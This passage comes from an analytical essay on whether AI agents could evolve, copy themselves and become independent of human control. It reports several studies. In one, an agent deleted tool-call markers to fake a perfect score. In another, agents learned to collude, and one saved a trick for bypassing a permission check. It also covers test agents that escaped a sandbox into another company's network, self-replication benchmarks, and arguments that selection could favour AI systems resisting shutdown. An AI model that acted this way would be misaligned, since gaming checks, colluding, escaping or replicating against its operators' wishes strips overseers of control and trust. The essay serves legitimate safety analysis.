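3. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Only the agent software varied, while the weights of the language model inside it stayed fixed. One lasting improvement let agents replace a particular piece of text in a file, whereas the original agent had to overwrite the whole file. Others made agents attempt a task several times and have a language model pick the best solution.

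The best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also carried over to a newer language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original software solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved version solved 59.5%.

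Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, the kind of temporary setback that Harris allows for. Agents improved less when the researchers removed the archive and made each new agent build on the latest one that still worked. They also improved less when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that better coders were better at designing their successors.

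The agents varied, inherited their parents' code and had unequal numbers of offspring, so they met Lewontin's conditions. But this was artificial selection, as Boudry says, and the agents could not change the rule for picking parents. It was also a search for good designs, and agents in the archive never died out or had to compete for survival. Later systems, including Hyperagents, also let agents edit the procedure that modifies them.

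### How objective can a test be?

In another run, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from inventing results. It sometimes wrote that it had run a test, and included made-up output, when it had run nothing. To detect this, their software added markers to the records whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

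One agent reached a perfect score after two rounds of changes. It had removed the markers from the records, although its instructions said not to change them. The problem remained, but the scoring program could no longer detect it. No person judged these agents, so Harris's recommendation does not prevent this kind of cheating, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers had already hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when they did not hide it.

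Hidden test data provide a stronger safeguard. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the software of an AI research agent. The agent can see its scores on public data while it works, but AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if the agent also does better on data hidden from it.

In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites of an agent and kept seven, so Lo and Zhao's assumption that every variant helps was far from true here. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that engineers had developed over two years. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking (raising a score without achieving its purpose) fell from 55% to 32%, although AIDE² had not selected for this. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites. Because AIDE² always rewrites the best agent so far, it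 is closer to a plain search than the Darwin Gödel Machine is.

Such tests work when success is measurable, as it is for weather forecasts or the speed of a program. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether an agent gives honest advice or how it would behave with more power. To assess these things, developers have to rely on human judgement, which a system may learn to exploit, or on a measurable substitute that leaves something out.

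Even a slightly wrong substitute for real success can do lasting damage. Suppose the evaluator in Lo and Zhao's model steers agents towards taking the first action 55% of the time, when 60% would be best. Testing more variants gets them to 55% sooner, but never to 60%. The lineage that already takes the first action 60% of the time will eventually outgrow the others, because selection acts on real success. But once the others have reached 55%, its advantage is only about 0.5% per generation. If it started as one individual in 10,000, it would need around 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

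### Agents that change without a new design

An AI agent can also change after its release without anyone redesigning it. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether experience can undo the training that made agents behave as intended. They kept the weights fixed but added each agent's past decisions and rewards to its instructions for the next round.

In the first experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to use a coding tool for mathematics. An agent lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. Before facing hard problems, the agents solved a growing number of easy ones, for which the tool was usually not worth the larger penalty. After five rounds, one trained version had reduced its use of the tool from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy on hard problems had dropped from 59% to 45%. The original model, without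 the extra training, fell only from 55% to 50%. The trained version therefore started out more accurate than the original and ended up less accurate, although the agents had picked up a bad habit rather than a selfish aim.

In the second experiment, eight agents decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. If at least four did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%; otherwise it shrank by 20%. The other agents' capital stayed the same. Training against collusion initially reduced the collusion rate from 77% to 36%, but the rate rose again as the agents saw that colluding was profitable. In one group, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When the researchers raised the threshold to six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often almost vanished.

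Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods offer limited protection. In their more encouraging third experiment, eight agents bargained over a number, with some assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. Trained agents rarely abandoned their roles in any of the six rounds, while untrained agents did so more often as the rounds went on. The effects of training can evidently last in some settings. All the trained agents in these experiments used small models.

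The researchers call these changes self-evolution, but no agent left copies or died out, so the agents were learning and imitating each other. In the collusion game, one could treat the strategy as a replicator, since agents copied it when it succeeded, but that would be sorting between two strategies that were available from the start.

What an agent learns in this way can pass to its successors if they receive its memory or train on its work. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. The agent saves the trick as a reusable skill and gets a high score for the task. If developers later train a new model on records of the agent's work, the model may learn the trick too, and deleting the skill from the first agent will not remove it from the new model.

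## Does cheap duplication make each AI copy a sovereign actor?

In Harris's model, AI programs design their successors, but people still decide how much computing power each program gets. A copy that found its own computing power would no longer depend on that decision. According to one analogy, cheap copying gives every AI system this independence.

The analogy is with a matter duplicator, an imaginary machine that copies any object, including food, fuel, weapons and itself. Its owner no longer needs shops, employers or trading partners, so nobody can put pressure on the owner by cutting off supplies. If the owner gives a second duplicator to a neighbour, the neighbour becomes just as independent. AI systems can copy themselves too, and they can do many kinds of skilled work. By this analogy, each copy would be a sovereign actor with large capabilities and no need for anyone else.

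This conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Copying an AI system is cheap.
2. A copy can do everything the original could do.
3. A copy can obtain whatever it needs to keep running.
4. Nobody can stop it.

### Owners and copies in fiction

SF Encyclopedia's *Matter Duplication* contrasts two stories about what a matter duplicator would do to an economy. In George O. Smith's "Pandora's Millions" (1945), cheap duplication of goods is a disaster, and people can have money only by using identium, an artificial metal that no machine can duplicate. Ralph Williams's "Business as Usual, During Alterations" (1958) assumes that the United States would switch from scarcity to abundance without much trouble.

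Damon Knight's novel *A for Anything* comes closest to the AI question because its duplicator also copies people. An anonymous inventor mails the machine, called a Gismo, to hundreds of people, and society collapses at once. Goods now cost nothing, so only human labour has value. By 2149 a wealthy minority lives off slaves, guards the Gismos closely, and has made hundreds of copies of the slaves it trusts most.

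The Gismo gives power to its owners but not to the people they copy, and even the most useful slaves, who have the most copies, own nothing. An AI copy resembles the owners if it controls the copying and has what it needs to run the new copies, but it resembles the slaves if a company copies it because customers like its work. Copies can become independent in Knight's world, where the slaves eventually revolt and kill most of their masters, but they have to take control of the Gismos first.

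### Copying software doesn't copy computers

Suppose the owner of a matter duplicator starts with one AI model, one computer and one solar panel. After ten rounds of doubling, the owner has 1,024 of each. Someone who can copy only files has 1,024 copies of the model, but still one computer and one solar panel. If the computer can run only one copy at full speed, 1,024 copies sharing it each get about a thousandth of its time.

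The only cheap part of duplicating an AI system is copying its file. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy at Hyperdimensional, points out in the 2026 essay *On the Loose* that the most advanced language models are unusual among computer programs because every running copy needs significant computation, and so energy and money. Ball calls this the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI, and most other limits would have to come from people.

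Copying software differs from duplicating matter mainly in what stays scarce. In Knight's novel, goods become free but labour stays scarce, so the people who own the duplicators enslave others. Copying AI systems makes skilled labour abundant but leaves chips and electricity as scarce as before. That favours the owners of chips and power stations, who for now are companies and governments.

The analogy would fit better if AI systems could also duplicate hardware. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, self-copying machines like Yudkowsky's nanodevices. He was particularly worried about how states would use them. A state that had assemblers before its rivals could build a decisive military force faster than ever before. It would also no longer need most of its people, because most workers make, move or grow things, and assemblers could do that work.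 Drexler feared that such a state might discard those people.

A state like this would have much of the independence that each AI copy would have under the analogy. But the state would be sovereign, and the individual assemblers would be its equipment. Its independence from workers and suppliers would not protect it from other states with assemblers. Mark Gubrud concluded in a paper in the Foresight Institute's archives that if assemblers are feasible, the world will ultimately need an integrated international security system. Robots that built chip factories and power stations would bring AI systems closer to Drexler's scenario, but each doubling would then take as long as building a factory, much longer than copying a file.

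### What a copy can and can't take with it

A copy with the original's instructions, tools and memory has the same skills, but it may be able to do much less in practice because much of what people and organisations can do depends on their position.

This problem came up in responses to *The Duplicator*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who has written about the long-term effects of AI. The essay borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people. The copies start with the original's memories and skills, and each costs something to make. Copies of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, could work at every level of the company and make decisions as he would. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could pursue all the ideas she has no time for.

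One reader replied that Pichai is in such demand because he is the chief executive. A company can't have 100 chief executives who overrule each other, so most of the copies would have his abilities but not his authority. Doudna's copies would lose less, since running an experiment doesn't depend on being the only Jennifer Doudna, but they would still need laboratories.

The same applies to an AI agent that buys supplies for a company. A copy running elsewhere could negotiate just as well, but it could spend the company's money only if the passwords were in its memory, and only until the company changed them. A copy keeps the original's knowledge, but other people can withdraw its access to accounts, tools and customers.

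### More copies or better minds?

Karnofsky's main subject is economic growth. More people have more ideas, which raise output, and higher output can support more people. This loop broke in modern times because richer people began to have fewer children, but a duplicator would restore it.

In Karnofsky's example, 100 people produce one unit of resources each, and making a copy of a person takes ten units, so they can make ten copies in the first year. Their ideas also raise productivity by 5%, so 110 people produce 115.5 units in the second year, enough for another 11 or 12 copies. The population grows by 10% in the first year and 10.5% in the second, and growth keeps accelerating. Karnofsky thinks the world economy could eventually double every year or even every month, until it ran into limits such as the amount of energy and the number of atoms available.

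Faster growth makes the whole population more powerful without making any one copy independent. Karnofsky's example also assumes that each extra person produces as much as the others. If 110 people had to share the tools of 100, each would produce a little less. He leaves open whether the result would be an end to material need or a "dystopian race" in which people make as many copies of themselves as possible to take over the population.

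There might also be far fewer copies than this picture suggests. Another reader of the essay argued that running one simulated person a thousand times faster would be better than running a thousand people at normal speed. Each of the thousand would have to spend time understanding a problem and then telling the others what they had found. The fast one could also work on improving itself, for example by adding working memory. Computers would then run a few very capable minds instead of many copies.

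How much extra machines speed up one mind depends on how well its computation can be spread over them. If a tenth of the steps have to happen one after another, then by Amdahl's law a thousand machines make a mind only 9.9 times faster. The same machines could run a thousand copies at normal speed. A few fast minds would probably be better at a long proof, and many copies would be better at answering a million customers. If a few improved minds used most of the computers, they might be powerful enough to act as sovereigns, but their power would come from the hardware rather than from cheap copying.

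### Earnings fall to running costs

A copy without its own hardware has to rent some, so it needs an income. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for decades that cheap copying would drive this income down. He mostly writes about uploads, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains, but the economic reasoning doesn't depend on where the software came from.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and belongings, and the copy would start from scratch. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. As long as lawyers earn more than that, she has reason to agree again, and each new copy adds to the competition. A few such uploads are enough to push lawyers' wages down to almost the lowest income any of them will accept. A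 large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

Hanson developed the idea in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). While writing it, he explained in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, what the wage for a job would fall to:

wage = H + T / n + E

Here H is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em. T is the cost of training an em for the job, a cost split among the n trained copies. E is the extra pay needed to get a second productive em to compete for that kind of work.

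Suppose clients pay $1 million a day for AI agents to review contracts. The hardware for each agent costs $20 a day, training costs come to $10,000 a day in total, and E is zero. As long as there is money left over, someone will use it to start more copies.

| Copies | Earnings per copy per day | Costs per copy per day | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $30 | $970 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $21 | $79 |
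| 49,500 | $20.20 | $20.20 | $0 |

If lower prices attracted more work, there would be more copies, but their earnings would still fall to about what they cost to run. A shortage of chips wouldn't help them either. If there were only enough hardware for 10,000 copies, each would earn $100 a day, but they would bid against each other for the hardware until its rent reached $99, and the owner of the computers would collect the extra $79. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues similarly that if some essential resource can't grow as fast as labour, human workers' wages can fall until they barely cover the cost of keeping the labour going, and that for AI this cost may be lower than what a person needs to live.

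In Hanson's earlier growth model, described in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, human wages first rise while machines do only some jobs and make people more productive at the rest, but can fall once machines do most jobs. The conclusion about copies assumes that they compete with each other. Copies that refused to undercut each other could keep their earnings higher.

A copy that barely breaks even is in a weak position to be sovereign. It has no savings, so it may not survive losing a client or a rise in its rent, and it can't afford to turn work down. It can exist without any particular employer's permission, but only as long as someone pays it every day.

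### Who decides which copies exist?

The copies in Hanson's scenario might not even keep their own earnings. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* points out that companies would pay for most of the copying. If Google had a thousand openings for programmers, it could find one excellent programmer and make a thousand copies of her. The review also describes how a company could get well-rested workers cheaply. One em goes on holiday every day, and each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, all of which remember a life of constant holidays. The company works the copies for 24 hours and then deletes them.

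Hanson expects such an economy to select for particular values. When wages fall, the most-copied uploads will be capable people willing to work for very little who value life even when it is hard. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks this selection would go further than Hanson admits. He asked at Econlib (2016) why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint.

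Caplan's point applies even more strongly to AI systems, which developers can train to be obedient before copying them. If owners decide what to copy, cheap copying lets them multiply the systems least likely to seek independence. If copies instead paid for their own copying, Hanson expects selection to favour lineages that get the highest long-term return on their investments, including investments in new copies. Uploads that copied themselves just because they liked having many copies would be numerous for a while, but they would spend their money badly and lose out in the end.

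Copying also makes an upload, or "em", vulnerable. Thieves who steal a single copy can make millions more and force them to work in secret. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that this becomes more tempting when wages are high. If an em costs $10 a year to run and earns $100, a slave owner gains $90 a year from each hidden copy, but that gain disappears if market wages fall to $10.

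Low wages would reduce this temptation, but they wouldn't free the copies. Hanson told io9 that supply and demand determine prices, not who owns what, and so can't settle whether ems would be slaves or autonomous citizens. Companies own today's AI systems and pay them nothing. Whether a copy becomes sovereign depends on who controls its hardware, money and file, and cheap copying alone doesn't give the copy control of any of these.

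### Agents that pay their own bills

An AI agent could still gain control of its own money and hardware, and four computer scientists at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, think this could happen soon. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it can carry out tasks without a person supervising it in real time.
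- **Resource autonomy:** it can earn and spend enough to keep running without a human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it can change its strategies and tools when conditions change.

They arrange these properties in four levels. At level 1, an agent can use tools, but a sponsor pays for everything and can switch the agent off. At level 2, it earns at least as much as it spends on running the model, rented computers, tools, fees and retries, but its host can still shut it down, however much money it has. At level 3, it can start copies of itself on other computers, and at level 4 it can also adapt when platforms or markets change.

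Some figures in the paper give a rough idea of how close level 2 might be. One agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The Chinese company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 for a week of continuous work. These are different systems, and the comparison leaves out other costs, but breaking even seems plausible. It would be harder to keep breaking even once thousands of other agents were publishing blog posts too.

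Qu and colleagues list four barriers to agents supporting themselves over the long term. Existing tests mostly give agents one task at a time, so they don't show whether an agent could stay profitable for months. Online platforms check identities and ban automated accounts. People can trick an agent into sending them its money. And an agent that keeps changing its methods may get worse, for example by concentrating on something that was profitable only briefly. Earlier attempts at self-supporting agents, including Spore.fun, mostly relied on one source of income, usually a cryptocurrency.

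### Copying faster than others can delete

An agent at level 3 becomes hard to eliminate when its copies start new ones faster than other parties take them down. Suppose each copy starts a new one every ten days on average and survives for 20 days on average. The number of copies will then tend to grow. But the first copy may be taken down before it starts another, and if takedowns happen at random, a line that starts from a single copy still has a 50% chance of dying out. For a line that starts from ten copies, the chance is about one in a thousand. If defenders get faster and copies survive for only eight days on average, the line will eventually die out however many copies there are.

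The calculation assumes that losing one copy doesn't make losing the others more likely. Identical copies probably violate this assumption because they have the same weaknesses. If a cloud company works out how to recognise one copy, it can remove all the others on its computers the same day. Copies that differ would be safer from this, though each change might break something.

Qu and colleagues reply to the objection that cloud companies and governments could prevent self-sovereign agents. They argue that an agent could spread over several providers and countries, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks such agents are impossible. But it doesn't support the duplicator analogy, which is about every copy, because the argument would hold even if controls removed 999 copies in 1,000 and only one escaped.

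### Whose aims would a self-sovereign agent pursue?

The word "sovereign" also suggests that an agent has aims of its own, but Qu and colleagues deliberately consider only agents that pursue goals set by their developers, such as making money for as long as possible. Such an agent can change its methods but not its goal. It could still be carrying out its developer's instructions after the developer has lost interest in it.

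Developers may also keep control of the money. The paper describes three arrangements. If each copy has its own wallet, the developer can't profit from the copies or control them. If all the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can stop them by withdrawing the funds. In an intermediate arrangement, each copy keeps what it needs and pays the developer a share of its surplus, like a tax. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to come first. The first self-supporting agents may therefore depend less on people's money and instructions than today's agents do, but more than the analogy suggests.

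Unlike the owner of a matter duplicator, even a fully self-sovereign agent would need other parties to buy its services, rent it computers, make chips and keep the power on. Some platforms already let agents hire people for physical tasks, which widens what an agent can do but also shows what it can't do alone. Such an agent could replace any one customer or supplier, but it would be helpless if all of them refused to deal with it.

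### Rogue agents that weren't sovereign

*On the Loose* begins with a recent case in which AI agents escaped their restrictions during internal testing at OpenAI. They exploited weaknesses in the testing environment, reached the open internet and got into Hugging Face's networks. Nobody had approved this or knew about it. But the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. The agents didn't copy them or try to find other computers, so OpenAI could have switched the agents off. Ball concludes that the agents were rogue but not sovereign.

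An AI system can be very capable and still lack independence. The agents could break into another company's networks, but they could not have kept running against OpenAI's wishes. An agent could also be sovereign without being rogue, for instance by doing lawful work and paying its own rent.

Ball nevertheless considers sovereign agents inevitable. They might escape during training, during testing or after release, and some people might free them on purpose. Ball reports having met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of such agents as performance art or because they refuse to believe that computation can be dangerous. A swarm could include models from several companies and run on dozens of cloud providers.

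It is plausible that someone will eventually release an agent that can support itself, because it takes only one person and capable models are available for download. But Ball is much less sure how many such agents there will be. If operating independently is not very profitable, there may be comparatively few, but they may also spread on a vast scale. He expects agents to compete for online odd jobs until the pay covers little more than their running costs, as Hanson's argument implies. He also expects many of them to turn to crime because it sometimes pays better.

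An agent that runs on stolen computing power doesn't have to earn money to pay for it, so falling wages would not stop it from multiplying. Its growth would be limited by how many poorly protected computers it could find and how soon their owners noticed.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK's AI Security Institute built *RepliBench* to test whether AI agents can copy themselves onto other computers and stay there. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, starting a copy on other computers, and keeping it running for a long time. The first five models the institute tested posed no credible threat of self-replication. They succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly, but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that lasted.

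In results from the third quarter of 2025, UK AISI found that the five best models of the time were all better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at starting copies and keeping access to the computers. The tests used simplified environments, often with simulated banks and cloud companies.

*RepliBench* tests the parts of self-replication separately. UK AISI explains that a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that can do them all might still fail to put them together. A perfect score also wouldn't mean that a model would try to replicate without being asked. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, combines five kinds of task into a single score for how well a model can replicate.

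In a more recent self-replication test, run by the research organisation Palisade in May 2026, models succeeded in 81% of attempts on poorly protected computers, up from 6% initially, according to the website Live in the Future. The site extrapolates that success will reach 95% around the end of 2026, but cautions that three data points are too few for a reliable forecast. The rise suggests that copying themselves is no longer a serious technical obstacle for the best models when security is weak.

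These tests mostly measure whether an AI system can start copies. They provide less evidence about whether the copies could pay for themselves for a year, or avoid being found by companies and police forces actively looking for them. A copy on poorly protected computers might not have to pay, but detection would then be a more pressing problem.

### From self-support to evolution

An AI agent that earns more than it spends can survive and use its savings to pay for copies of itself. The copies will differ, pass on what they have learned and compete, so they will evolve.

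An agent that translates documents might keep notes on which clients pay late and give these notes to its copies, each of which would add notes of its own. Copies with better notes would earn more and could afford more copies, so the population would meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection.

The number of copies can grow even if most agents keep their savings or pay them to their developers, because, as with Hanson's lawyers, only a few agents need to spend their savings on copies. The greater uncertainty about survival is how long an agent's profits would last once others had copied its business.

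The last step is the weakest, at least if "evolve" means cumulative selection and not just sorting. If agents read each other's notes, useful differences between their lines soon disappear. Competition for clients would also make each generation take longer. If a new copy needs $200 to get started, an agent with a profit of $5 a day can fund one every 40 days. At that pace, a 10% better variant would need 97 rounds, or over ten years, to go from 1% of the population to 99%. If competition cut the profit to 20 cents a day, saving for a single copy would take 1,000 days.

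Bankruptcies could make selection much faster, because an agent that loses money may disappear within days. That would still be sorting, but its effects could be serious. If honest translation barely covers the rent and fraud pays well, most of the agents left after a few months may be fraudulent, even though no new ability has evolved.

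## Would copies of one AI act together or compete?

The translation agents compete for clients even if they started as copies of the same agent. They would earn more if they agreed not to undercut each other. Whether they would keep such an agreement affects how many actors there are, because a thousand copies that follow one plan are a single powerful actor, while a thousand that each look after themselves are more like many small traders.

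Whether copies act together or compete affects what selection acts on. If copies earn money and multiply separately, selection acts on individual instances. If they pool their earnings, selection acts on whole groups, which grow or shrink together. If a company decides how many copies to run, selection acts mostly on the company and its model.

Companies control most large groups of copies today. Suppose a company uses 1,000 copies of one model to search DNA databases for new enzymes. The copies share an operator and a project, so they have little to compete for. Copies that controlled their own money might compete more.

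### Why a copy might accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour copies willing to sacrifice themselves for their group. Like Hanson, he was writing about emulations, which are software models of human brains. He called a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

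Most people don't want to die, so Shulman had to explain why an emulation might agree to deletion. One reason comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as someone in the future having your memories and intentions. On this kind of view, if last night's backup replaces you, you lose only a day's memories. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies.

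An emulation that regards deletion as death might still accept it for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies of her carried on her projects.

AI systems may need much less persuading than people to accept being stopped, though their willingness matters only if they could resist. People evolved to fear death, but developers can try to train a model that has no wish to keep running, and many instances already stop at the end of a conversation.

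### What the group gains

Deletion is useful because it frees computing power for a better copy. Because people work much better at some times than at others, a superorganism could save an emulation when it was rested and focused, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates this could multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. AI agents don't get tired, but they can lose track of long tasks, so restarting them from a well-prepared state could have a similar benefit.

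The group could also experiment on its members by teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, using the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. Selection would then continue within the group, under the group's own control.

Shulman thinks the same methods could also let the group create members it can trust. The group could test one saved version exhaustively, including in staged situations, and then run any number of copies with the same loyalties. It would delete each copy before experience had much time to change its values. Such copies could work together without contracts or courts. They could limit their own numbers to keep their wages up, which would solve the translation agents' problem.

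All this depends on how good the tests are. If the saved version has a rare flaw that the tests miss, every copy has it too, and restarting a copy from that version brings the flaw back.

### Hamilton's rule for exact copies

Selection can favour sacrifice even if no copy has thought about personal identity. By Hamilton's rule, r × b > c, it favours any help between exact copies that gives the recipient more (b) than the helper loses (c), because their relatedness, r, is 1. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit of computing time, and a sibling with a more profitable task gains as much from it as from 1.2 units of its own. If both turn computing time into new copies at the same rate, the sum for exact copies is:

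1 × 1.2 = 1.2, which is more than 1

Selection favors the help because the lineage gains 0.2 units. For ordinary siblings, relatedness (r) is ½, so the benefit multiplied by r is only 0.6. That is less than the cost, so selection opposes the same sacrifice.

Relatedness here concerns whatever inherited feature makes the agent help. If that feature is in the weights, two copies remain fully related in this respect even if their memories diverge. If it is an instruction in notes that agents can rewrite, relatedness can fall. Suppose 10% of all agents have the instruction, and when an agent has it, only 80% of its siblings do too. Relatedness is then (0.8 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.78. The left side of the rule drops to 0.93, and the sacrifice no longer satisfies the rule.

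The rule also applies only if there are other kinds of agent to outcompete. If all agents are identical, helping a sibling can't make the helpful type more common. Helping also has no evolutionary benefit if an operator always gives the lineage exactly 1,000 places, because any extra copies of one sibling then displace copies of another.

### Competition between groups

Like Hanson, Shulman expected emulations' wages to fall until they barely covered the cost of hardware. At that point, even a small productivity advantage can decide which groups survive. Suppose a day of computing costs $20 and each independent copy earns exactly that. A superorganism whose members get 20% more done earns $24 a day per copy. If its expansion raises the cost of computing to $22 a day, it still makes $2 a day on each copy, while independent copies lose $2 a day and eventually have to shut down.

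Governments could forbid such groups, but Shulman feared that countries with strict rules would fall behind those without them. His most extreme example is a war in which the side that strikes first destroys the enemy but loses 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Individuals who care about their own lives would find this terrible, but a superorganism might accept it because it could replace its members as soon as it had new hardware.

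The military argument is weaker than the economic one because a country that lost 90% of its computers and power stations might take years to recover, even though copies of a file are easy to replace. The economic argument needs only a modest advantage that rivals can't obtain. But companies that run AI systems can already restart and delete instances without asking them, so a superorganism would have a clear advantage over copies that insist on staying alive, though perhaps none over an ordinary company with obedient AI.

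### Goals that refer to "me"

Superorganisms hold together because their members want the same thing. Exact copies may want different things if their goal refers to themselves. Suppose an agent tries to get as much money as possible into "my account". If someone copies it and gives the copy a separate account, the two have the same goal word for word, but each wants the money in its own account.

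Suppose two copies of an AI each have the goal "earn money for me", and a client offers up to $100 for a job that takes $20 of computing. Each copy gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to $20. If both copies instead wanted to raise money for a particular hospital, it wouldn't matter which of them got the job, and one could charge the full $100 while the other looked for work elsewhere. Philosophers call words such as "me", "here" and "now" indexical because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when.

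An agent that cares about its own future has a reason, before it is copied, to prevent this conflict between its copies. Shulman imagines an emulation, A, that is about to become two emulations, B and C, and cares equally about both. A would want B and C to care equally about each other, since they would then waste less on fighting. But once B exists and cares only about its own future, it has no such reason to help C. A would therefore have to change its successors' goals before the copying, in a way they couldn't easily undo.

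A shared goal about the world doesn't guarantee agreement either. One copy might conclude from its work that the hospital should invest the money, and another that the hospital should spend it at once. The Spore.fun agents Adam and Eve had identical settings but soon disagreed in public. Frequent restarts would limit such differences, but they would also erase whatever the copies had learned since the last save, so the agents that learn most from experience would lose the most.

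Instructions are a more immediate source of conflict for today's AI agents. If a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate, the two copies have opposing goals from the first message, even though their weights are identical.

### Would they become one agent?

In online discussions about AI safety, some people expect advanced AI systems to coordinate so well that they will act as a single agent. Two systems might even merge by adopting a joint goal that gives some weight to each of their original goals. Sceptics reply that current systems can't do this and that coordination will improve gradually. They also see no strong reason why a system would automatically unite with its copies, which may have indexical goals, meaning goals that refer to the particular copy that holds them. Others answer that gradual improvement can still end with systems that act as one.

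As the sceptics say, copying alone doesn't produce a common goal. But gradual progress is reassuring only if people notice it and respond, and competition may discourage a response. The forum post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that this ability is probably important to an AI system's competitiveness, and that a system that lets people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If so, selection could work against systems that accept human control, even if nobody objects to the control itself.

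Another participant rejects counting AI systems at all, arguing that any two that can communicate already behave like one system with a combined goal. In this sense, two people also form one agent, although not a very capable one if they want different things. A reader of *The Pando Problem*, an essay about AI individuality, suggests more usefully that many AI products may resemble organisations more than individuals. These products pass work between parts that have different instructions, and sometimes different models, and that leave notes for each other.

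A machine-learning engineer suggests preventing AI systems from coordinating by blocking all messages between them. This would make joint plans much harder, but copies that reason alike may still make matching choices without communicating.

### Experiments with similar players

The usual test of this idea is the prisoner's dilemma. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player 1 point more whatever the other does. But an exact copy with the same instructions will probably make the same choice, so the likely outcomes are 2 points each or 1 point each.

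Philosophers disagree about whether a copy's tendency to make the same choice is a good reason to cooperate with it. It is under evidential decision theory, because a player's own choice is evidence of what the copy will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice doesn't cause the copy to do anything.

Kundu and colleagues worked out how similar the players have to be for the first kind of reasoning to support cooperation. Suppose both plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting. If the other would make the same change with probability b, defecting yields on average:

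b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

This is less than the 2 points from cooperating if b is more than ½. Above that level, a player who expects both to defect also does better by switching to cooperation.

The researchers then told nine language models that the other player's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own, and collected ten answers for each percentage. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine almost always defected. Six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change coming before 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, 70% of the time, but never at 100%. It did cooperate with very similar players when the researchers told it how they had measured similarity.

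In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to get points for themselves, and seldom mentioned the total for both players. Such self-interested cooperation would not lead a copy to accept deletion for its group. An agent could also easily exploit it by pretending to be similar. When the similarity score was said to come from random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested recognised it as meaningless, and even these two sometimes cooperated if the score was 100%.

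Being the same model may matter less than expecting the other player to reason the same way, according to an earlier study that Kundu and colleagues cite. Experiments that told models only their opponent's name had mixed results. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a game of 20 rounds. In each round, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pot, which grows by 60% and is shared equally. In two studies, the researchers told models that they were playing against themselves when the opponent was another model. In the first, this changed average contributions by up to about 4 points. Most models contributed less when told this if they had been instructed to serve the common good, and more if they had been instructed to be selfish.

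Only the third study used real copies, with four instances of the same model in each game. When instructed to serve the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round if it knew the other players were copies of itself. When instructed to be selfish, it behaved about the same either way. Llama 4 Maverick, when instructed to be selfish, contributed less if it knew it was playing with copies. These results don't support a general rule that AI systems favour their copies.

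### Copies are better at matching than at dividing work

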